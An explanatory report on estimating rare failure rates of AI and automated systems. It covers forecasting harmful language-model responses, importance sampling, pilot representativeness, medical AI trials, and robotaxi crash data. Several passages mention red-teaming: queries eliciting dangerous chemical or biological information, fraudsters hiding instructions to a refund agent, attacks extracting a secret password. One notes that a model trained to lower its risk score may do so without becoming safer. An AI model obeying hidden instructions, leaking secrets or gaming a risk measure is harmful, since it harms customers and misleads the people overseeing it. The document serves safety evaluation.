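According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns. The researchers expect a straight line because they assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this plot.

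As an illustration, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of one quarter. On a straight line it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Share of queries | Chance of a harmful response is at least | Source |
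|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

The researchers use the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a deployment and the share of queries above a chosen danger level. They also forecast the chance that at least one of n responses will show the behaviour, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). That chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

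In the main experiment, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all designed to elicit information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Generating enough responses to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments the team instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful response from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

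Forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

For comparison, the team fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which assumes that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution. This baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

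The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries to estimate how likely each query was to produce the harmful information. In some trials, no test query had a 50% chance of producing it, but a later query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those trials.

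The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers start using it for something new. Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of queries. They expect the line to hold for deployments of billions of queries, but this would be too expensive to check.

### When the riskiest queries are of a different kind

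Even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test may contain none of the most dangerous ones. Suppose that in one refund request in 10,000, a fraudster hides instructions to the agent. A pilot of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no such request, while a full year would contain about 100. The retailer would learn almost nothing about these attacks from a line fitted to the ten riskiest ordinary requests.

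Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. For all eleven models (270 million to 32 billion parameters), the forecast was too low for the worst prompt. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

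This result is much worse than the one Jones and colleagues reported. A likely reason is that a single model wrote all the earlier queries, so those on any one topic may have resembled each other more than real prompts do. The real prompts are closer to what a deployed system receives, so a forecast from a small pilot could easily be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can solve the problem if common queries carry little information about rare ones. They propose retraining the model so that its risk on rare queries follows the line. In one test, a model had to keep a password secret. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. They trained only models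 with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may do so without becoming safer.

Angell and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions. They could reliably use estimates on 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both groups. They also found that a harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so even a familiar request may be risky when reworded.

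### Near misses

Accidents are rare, but near misses are more common and may help to predict them. General Motors popularised this approach to road safety in 1968, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021). The simplest version uses the ratio of crashes to near misses. Suppose human drivers in a city have one crash for every 1,000 near misses, and a robotaxi fleet drives 1 million miles with 50 near misses and no crashes. At the human ratio, the fleet's crash rate would be 0.05 per million miles. The absence of crashes alone gives an upper bound of 3 per million miles, 60 times as high.

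The estimate depends on the ratio of crashes to near misses. If the fleet actually has one crash for every 20 near misses, its crash rate is 2.5 per million miles, and it would still have about an 8% chance of covering its first million miles without a crash.

The ratio of near misses to crashes is probably different for an automated car than for human drivers. People often notice a hazard late and brake hard, which produces many near misses for each crash. An automated car may react quickly to everything it detects but fail to detect an object and hit it without braking. If the record of near misses comes from the car's own sensors, it will also leave out near misses with objects they didn't detect.

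*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crashes of automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes in the United States. The mix of crash types differed between automated and human driving under every definition of a reportable crash that the researchers used, so a single ratio taken from human driving is unlikely to fit an automated fleet.

Extreme value theory can estimate collision frequency without borrowing a ratio. Researchers measure how close a vehicle comes to a collision, fit the tail of those measurements and extend it to the point where a collision occurs. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) applied this method to 250,000 km of driving, and its estimate of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. The data came from human drivers so that the estimate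 could be compared with a reference, as Åsljung (2017) explains in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, so the agreement doesn't show that the method works for automated driving.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of measurement also significantly changed the conclusions. A measure of how close the vehicle is to the point where it can no longer avoid a collision worked better than one based on the collision itself. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, have since estimated the average time between failures from Volvo's field data, using a measure of how hard a vehicle needs to brake.

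*Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* (Alozi and Hussein, 2022) uses near misses to predict 2.3 to 3.7 collisions between automated cars and pedestrians per million kilometres, or about 4 to 6 per million miles. The RAND benchmark for human drivers was only 1.9 reported crashes of every kind per million miles. Part of the gap may exist because police reports omit many minor collisions and city streets have more pedestrians than the average road. Such predictions still need to be checked against actual collisions before anyone relies on them.

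Near misses can be useful warnings even when nobody knows how many would have led to failures. Suppose the retailer's software blocks the agent from opening the customer file and records each attempt. Three attempts in 3,000 requests would show that the agent repeatedly takes a step that could lead to a leak. The firm would have good reason to fix this before giving the agent wider access.

### Testing risky cases on purpose

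Testers can also include a larger share of risky cases than real use contains, then give those cases less weight to correct for this. Statisticians call this importance sampling. They weight each result by p/q, where p is the probability of that case in real use and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of a retailer's refund requests include an altered receipt. Its AI agent wrongly pays 1% of these and makes no other mistakes, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no failures. If the retailer instead tests 1,500 requests with altered receipts and 1,500 without, it should see about 15 failures. Altered receipts make up 50% of the test but 1% of real use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is therefore 15/50 divided by 3,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

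The retailer should run this test on a copy of its systems, because the test is meant to provoke failures. Schwarzer and Niekum studied forecasting partly because deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

The same idea works inside a language model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling estimated very small probabilities better than extrapolating from the model's internal values did, and that both beat random sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, then reweighted the results. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than random sampling and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. However, it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a retailer that rents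 a model from a supplier seldom has.

Another approach, called subset simulation, moves towards severe failures in steps. Testers might take the worst tenth of their results, generate variations on those cases, take the worst tenth of the new results, and continue. After three rounds, they reach outcomes with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Åsljung (2022) used this technique in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* to estimate collision risk for simulated vehicles.

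*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models that sometimes produce extremely long and costly responses. The adapted method needs only the model's responses, and as few as 200 queries could be enough. Because it generates its own artificial prompts, the researchers present the resulting probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

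*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that importance sampling works only if the test can produce every kind of failure that matters. If nobody at the retailer thinks to include hidden instructions in the test, the estimate will leave out the failures they cause, and nothing in the results will show the omission.

If the retailer draws the 1,500 requests without altered receipts at random from real use, they may include a danger nobody thought of. The chance of this is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, but n is now 1,500 instead of 3,000. By devoting half the requests to a risk it has imagined, the retailer has roughly halved its chance of finding a rare risk it hasn't imagined. This is a reason to limit the agent's powers as well as test it, since an agent without access to the customer file cannot leak it, whatever the request contains.

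## Whether the trial resembles later use

The upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate of the retailer's refund agent holds for later use only if the mix of requests stays the same as in the pilot. If the mix shifts towards harder requests, the agent will make more mistakes per thousand, even though nobody has changed it.

### The operational profile

Engineers describe this mix with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of situation that occur in use and the share of each. The idea comes from John Musa's work on software reliability in the early 1990s. In training slides, Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service. Answered voice calls make up 18% of its work, unanswered voice calls 17%, faxes 15%, and other kinds the rest.

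Let q be the share of one kind of situation in later use, and p the system's failure rate on that kind. With k kinds, the expected failure rate in later use is:

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

In the refund pilot, only 10 of the 3,000 requests were disputed, meaning that the customer and the shop disagreed about what had happened. The retailer expects disputes to make up 10% of requests over a full year. If the agent wrongly pays 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 50 disputed ones, the formula gives these results:

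| | Pilot | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disputed requests | 0.33% | 10% |
| Expected failure rate | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected wrong payments | 0.2 in 3,000 requests | 2,000 in 1,000,000 requests |

An agent like this would have a 79% chance of finishing the pilot without a wrong payment.

The retailer doesn't know these failure rates, so it has to work with upper bounds. For ten disputed requests without a failure, it solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 and gets a bound of about 26%. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases and would give 30%. If disputed requests failed 26% of the time, they alone would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate. That is 26 times the bound the retailer calculated from all 3,000 requests, and amounts to 26,000 wrong payments a year.

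Ten requests are too few to rule out such poor performance, though hardly anyone would expect it. To bring the contribution from disputes down to 0.1 percentage points, the retailer needs about 300 disputed requests without a failure. At the pilot's rate of one dispute in 300 requests, collecting them would take about 90,000 requests. The retailer could collect them much faster by sending the agent disputes from across the whole business, with staff still checking the payments.

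### Reweighting the record

If the mix of requests in later use differs from the pilot's, a statistician can reweight the pilot record to match, as in importance sampling. Each disputed request would then count 30 times and each ordinary one about 0.9 times. A single wrong payment would give an estimated failure rate of 0.03% if it occurred on an ordinary request and 1% if it occurred on a disputed one.

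The retailer saw no failures in its pilot, so its estimated failure rate is zero whatever weights it uses. Reweighting only shows how little evidence the pilot provided about one-tenth of the future work.

Reweighting the pilot's results can't help with a kind of request that the pilot never contained. If 1% of later requests will come from business customers and the pilot had none, the pilot data can't rule out that the agent will get all of them wrong, which adds one percentage point to the upper bound on its error rate. The retailer can test the agent on such requests, find other evidence about them, or keep sending them to staff.

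Even for kinds that did appear, reweighting assumes that the pilot's cases resemble later ones of the same kind. The ten disputes may have concerned cheap lamps, while most later disputes concern laptops. The retailer could treat these as separate kinds, but then it would have fewer cases of each. It also has to predict what share of later cases each kind will make up. If it can't, it can safely claim only the bound for the worst kind, which is 26% here.

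Such adjustments can be valuable when there is enough data and the categories are well chosen. A later section describes one example, the adjustment for the mix of streets in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

### How a pilot becomes unrepresentative

Developers often choose trial sites with good equipment and willing staff. In a Temple University study of photographs for AI screening of diabetic eye disease, those from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. A pilot in the eye clinics alone would have made unusable photographs seem much less common.

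Trial users may also differ from later users. Volunteers are probably more comfortable with the technology than people who don't volunteer, and staff can influence who takes part.

Users' skill affects a system's reliability because users supply its inputs. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment where chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers typed the questions themselves, the results were worse than with a Google search. A hospital that piloted a chatbot among its doctors would therefore learn little about how well it would work for the public.

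Harm also depends on what users do with the output. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians had used a language model between July and September 2024. The model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In a pilot limited to the most careful clinicians, fewer would presumably have reached the final notes.

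Firms also tend to start with easy tasks, which sensibly limits the harm from early mistakes. The retailer's pilot may have included only ten disputes because staff handled most of them themselves. The clean record still applies to the agent's work as long as staff keep doing this, but not once the firm hands over the disputes, which it may do because the pilot went well.

A short trial can miss whole seasons. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities that enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Random assignment made the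 comparison fair for those patients over those 12 weeks, but the trial can't show how the model would handle an illness that peaks in December, or whether its advice caused harm that took months to appear.

Over a longer period, people also find new uses for a system. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, which users pushed into posting offensive messages within a day. Customers of the refund agent might start asking it for discounts or legal advice, which would add new kinds of requests to its profile.

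Attackers are a harder problem because they repeat whatever works, so the kinds of request the system fails on most often become more common. A pilot of 3,000 requests offers them little to gain, and they may not even know about it. Once the agent handles 1,000,000 requests a year, someone who finds a story that works half the time can use it repeatedly or sell it to others. If such requests grew from nothing to 1% of the total, the agent would make 5,000 wrong payments a year. Reweighting the pilot's requests could not have predicted this, because none of them were of this kind.

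### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't treat the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed a deep-learning system that could detect the damage with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

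Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the system required better images than clinics with limited resources could provide.

*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a system that its developers trained on high-quality scans and designed to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes were healthy. Several clinics also had slow internet connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

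These findings are consistent with the accuracy figure, which described images good enough for the system to read. The clinics' operational profile included a large share of images too poor to read, which were rare in the laboratory.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on a later, larger Thai trial, which measured accuracy in use among 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and gave about as few false alarms.

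So the system performed well on the images it accepted. But Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in a trade magazine, notes that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this trial. The trial also excluded people already diagnosed with advanced disease and those whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph. The trial's accuracy figures therefore apply to routine screening of the remaining patients.

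Google has since expanded the programme. By October 2024 the system had supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to Google, and the company was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand, as HIT Consultant (2024) reported.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked how well the algorithm had worked in India. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google or its partners, drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites in the state of Tamil Nadu. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph to set the standard, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

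Among the photographs it could grade, the system detected 97.0% of cases of severe or proliferative disease, the two most advanced stages. It classified the other cases as moderate disease, which also led to a referral, so every patient with advanced disease in the sample got one. The system still couldn't grade 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues studied. The human graders found only 13.1% ungradable.

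The sample contained 146 photographs showing advanced disease. The system missed none of them, which puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with advanced disease since 2019. A 2% miss rate among that many patients would mean about 450 missed cases, so the evidence on missed advanced disease is much weaker than one might expect from a total of 600,000 screenings.

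The Indian data also allow a useful reweighting. The system couldn't grade the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger ones. About a third of the sample was over 60. In a clinic where 80% of patients were, the formula predicts that the system would fail to grade 29% of photographs:

0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 14.9% = 29%

Each age group contained more than 1,500 people, so both rates are fairly precise. The prediction could still be wrong for a clinic with different cameras or lighting, but it gives the managers a better basis for planning than the overall figure of 20.9%.

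### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model to predict which patients will develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, many presumably reassured that so many others were using it.

Several outside teams, including one led by Andrew Wong in 2021, then tested it and found that it was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated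 Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models performed worse, and less consistently, in outside tests than in the company's own.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the sepsis model's results. One is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they may learn little from a model that relies on those orders. Another is that the model did not generalise well beyond the hospitals where Epic had developed it.

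Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients' records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using predictions the model made during routine care. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

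| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Patients without sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The differences between sites were still large, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

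These figures also show how reweighting can fail. At MetroHealth the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 4% of those without it. An analyst who knew only these rates and that sepsis was more common in Oregon might apply the same rates there. Of 1,000 Oregon patients, 64 would have sepsis. The model would flag about 38 of them and about 37 of the 936 others, so roughly half of the flagged patients would have sepsis. The actual share was 26%, because the model flagged 12% of Oregon patients without sepsis, three times the rate at MetroHealth.

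The analyst wrongly assumed that patients without sepsis were alike in both places. The Oregon data came from a single large academic hospital, where patients stayed longer and more of the sepsis began after they had left the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think that complex patients and hospital-acquired infections make prediction harder. Each site had also trained its own version of the model, which may explain some of the difference.

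The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour in hospital without a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Like the people whose photographs the retinal system rejected, they matter when a hospital decides how much to rely on the model, but its accuracy figures don't include them.

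By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. A hospital that hasn't yet done so would learn more from the results at whichever of the four health systems it most resembles than from the average of all four.

### When broad use is better than a test set

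A broad release often provides more varied evidence than any test set, because thousands of early users will try things that no tester would think of. For example, only use in real clinics showed how poor light and slow internet connections would affect Google's screening system.

A larger trial also helps because it includes more examples of rare kinds of request. A kind that makes up one request in 10,000, like the hidden instructions discussed earlier, will probably be missing from a small random test set but should appear about 100 times in a million real uses. If none of those led to a failure, the developer could put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for that kind. The bound would be much tighter for more common kinds. If schools accounted for only 1% of a chatbot's first million conversations, those 10,000 conversations, if none failed, would give a bound of 3 in 10,000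 before the developer started selling widely to schools.

But the reply holds only if the early users include the kinds of people who will use the system later, with similar reasons to misuse it. Even a million conversations with invited programmers would include none from schools. The system also needs the same powers in both periods, since fraudsters gain nothing from an agent that can draft refunds but not issue them. And the developer must be able to separate results by type of user. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers and software developers use the same models very differently, so an overall figure can hide poor performance for one group. If the developer keeps the conversations, it can also replay them to test a new version, as a later section discusses.

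When a failure is serious and the situations that cause it are rare, a carefully designed test set can be better than broad use. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight commercial screening systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London. The researchers made the study large enough to measure accuracy on rare but dangerous disease in each ethnic group. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of the 1,978 visits by patients with active proliferative disease. A trial with 900 visits, the size of the patient group in the 2018 trial that led to the first American clearance of such a system, would have included only about nine such visits at the London rate. Even if a system detected all nine, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 28%.

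The London study also shows that a change in the mix of cases doesn't always matter. Each system's results usually varied by less than two percentage points across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. If failure rates are the same for every kind of case, the formula gives the same answer whatever the mix. The systems differed far more from one another, with false-alarm rates for people with no visible disease ranging from 4.3% to 61.4%. For a hospital choosing between them, the choice of system therefore matters more than small differences between its patients and London's.

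Outsiders can judge whether a trial resembles later use only if the developer publishes what the trial included. The most important figures are the numbers of cases and failures for each kind of case, because a total doesn't show whether one kind had only ten cases. The developer should also give the trial's dates and explain how it chose the sites and users, how many people declined to take part, and which cases the system rejected or passed to staff. Readers also need the mix of cases the developer expects in later use, so that they can redo the reliability estimate if they expect a different mix.

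Brant and colleagues come close to this standard. They report their patients' ages and sex, the share from rural sites, the makes of camera, the number of cases at each stage of disease and the share of ungradable photographs. They also acknowledge that patients from Tamil Nadu may not represent India as a whole.

For the refund pilot, a useful disclosure could be as short as "2,990 ordinary requests and 10 disputed ones, with no wrong payments". Readers who see only "3,000 requests without a wrong payment" cannot tell that the agent has handled very few disputes. If the retailer considers the breakdown commercially sensitive, it could show it to an independent auditor instead of publishing it.

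## Trials in which people supervise the system

Suppose the staff in the refund pilot stopped 12 of the 3,000 payments. The field record would still show no failures, but if all 12 payments were wrong, the agent alone would have failed on 0.4% of requests (95% interval about 0.2% to 0.7%). At that rate, the agent would make about 4,000 wrong payments over 1,000,000 requests without the staff check. The earlier bound of 1,000 a year applied only to the agent and the staff together.

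If p is the agent's failure rate and s is the share of its errors that staff stop, the failure rate of the two together is:

p(1 − s)

A trial in which no errors get through limits only the product of the agent's error rate and the share of errors that staff miss. If staff catch 95% of errors and nobody logs the payments they stop, the bound of 1 in 1,000 for the agent and staff together is compatible with an agent that fails on 1 request in 50. The retailer therefore needs a log of every intervention, including what the agent was about to do.

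The count of 12 may also need correcting. An employee may have stopped a correct payment out of caution or after misreading the refund policy. If four of the 12 payments were correct, the estimate falls to 0.27%. Staff may also have approved wrong payments unnoticed. If they catch 80% of errors, they probably missed two in addition to the eight they caught, which raises the estimate to 0.33%.

A catch rate of 80% may be too high. In the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, clinicians kept fewer than half of a language model's harmful recommendations out of their final notes.

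### Reconstructing what would have happened

To decide whether an intervention prevented a failure, an assessor has to work out what would have happened without it. This is fairly easy for a refund, because the agent had already prepared the payment. A second employee, who doesn't know which payments the first one stopped, can judge it against the policy. It is harder when an employee takes over partway through a longer task, such as at the third of ten steps, because the agent might have corrected its mistake at the fourth.

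Driving is harder still, because other people react to the car. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo dealt with this. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each disengagement, the company estimated what the car would have done next:

1. It ran the car's software in a simulation, starting from the car's position and speed just before the operator took over and using the recorded sensor data.
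2. It checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If so, it replaced that road user's recorded movements with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, it estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step matters because the recorded movements were responses to the operator's actions. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and a driver who followed the recorded path would run into it, though a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

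The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, one of them during a further 65,000 miles without an operator. The simulations produced 27 more, so counting only actual contacts would have left out more than half of the total. Five of the eight outcomes severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle were simulated.

These numbers depend on the model. In one case, an operator avoided a car coming the wrong way at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react, so the simulated car hit the stationary one at 29 mph. If they had assumed a late swerve, the simulation might have shown no collision. Their model gives a single response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary.

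The model could also have missed collisions. It predicted no contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements. The other 27 led to simulated contact, so there were at least 27,000 disengagements. Most had nothing to do with safety, but if the model wrongly predicted no contact in one in 1,000, the true number of prevented contacts would be about double. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted driver could have turned a harmless case into a crash.

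According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses closed-course tests to check some of its assumptions, such as how the car performs when it brakes hard. These tests are less useful for checking how another driver on a public road would have reacted.

The result also depends on which software version is simulated. Schwall and colleagues used the version that was in the car at the time of each disengagement. The newest version might have had fewer collisions, but that result would have been misleading because its engineers had already learned from those disengagements.

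### Disengagement counts

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements, and commentators have often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. This is a poor measure of safety, because fewer than one in 1,000 of Waymo's disengagements in Phoenix would have led to any contact. California's definition is narrower than Waymo's and covers only certain safety-related disengagements, which excludes many harmless cases, but each company still has to judge which disengagements qualify.

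The number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the operators are. Suppose two companies with equally good software each drive 100,000 miles, and each would have had one crash without its operators. One tells its operators to take over at the first doubt and reports 100 disengagements, while the other tells them to wait until the last moment and reports ten. The second company looks ten times better, although its testing puts the public at greater risk.

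A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier roads. To compare two companies fairly, an assessor would need to know where each drove and how many interventions prevented a collision.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla began carrying invited passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs (2026) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. That is one crash per 55,000 miles, with a 95% interval from one per 29,000 to one per 122,000.

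Jacobs compares this with human drivers in the United States, who have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or an estimated one per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. By these figures, Tesla's cars crashed roughly four to nine times as often as human drivers do.

By February 2026, Tesla had disclosed 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026). Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on about 800,000 paid miles. The added data narrow the interval to between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000, but they don't make the comparison with human drivers any fairer.

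One problem is that many of the crashes were very minor. In one, a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, and in another, a car hit a fixed object at 2 mph. Few people would call the police about either. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported to the police, and that estimate excludes contacts that cause no damage. If the police would have recorded only three of Tesla's first nine crashes, the rate would be one crash per 167,000 miles. With so few crashes, the interval would run from one per 57,000 miles to one per 810,000 miles, which includes the human rate.

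The monitors distort the comparison in the opposite direction. The nine crashes are those that neither the software nor the monitor prevented. If monitors prevented two crashes for each one that happened, the software alone would have crashed about once every 19,000 miles. Without a log of the monitors' interventions, outsiders can't tell how many crashes they prevented.

Supervisors can also cause crashes. Tesla initially had NHTSA withhold the details of its crashes, so one report from September 2025 revealed little more than that the car was turning right. The regulator later released the descriptions, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote employees had been driving in at least two cases. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up and drove over the curb into a metal fence. In January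 2026, another remote operator hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. A count of crashes caused by the software should exclude both, but they belong in a record of the whole service because the cars needed help.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July the company's head of AI claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Those miles were only about 15% of the roughly 2.5 million paid miles that Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, gives for the service at the time. By the rule of three, even if there were no notable incidents in 380,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one per 127,000 miles.

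The word "notable" also leaves room for judgement. The analyst's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's data from May to July, so at least six had happened before Tesla made its claim. They may all have been trivial, but only a rule set in advance could settle whether they count as notable.

By the end of September, Motorhead's count had reached 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about one per 83,000 miles, with an interval from one per 56,000 to one per 130,000. This interval overlaps heavily with the one for the first nine crashes, so the data don't show whether the cars crash more or less often without monitors. The service had also spread to other cities by then. Most of the impacts were still slight. Across all 43 reports, with and without monitors, the median speed before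 the crash was 1 mph and the highest 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

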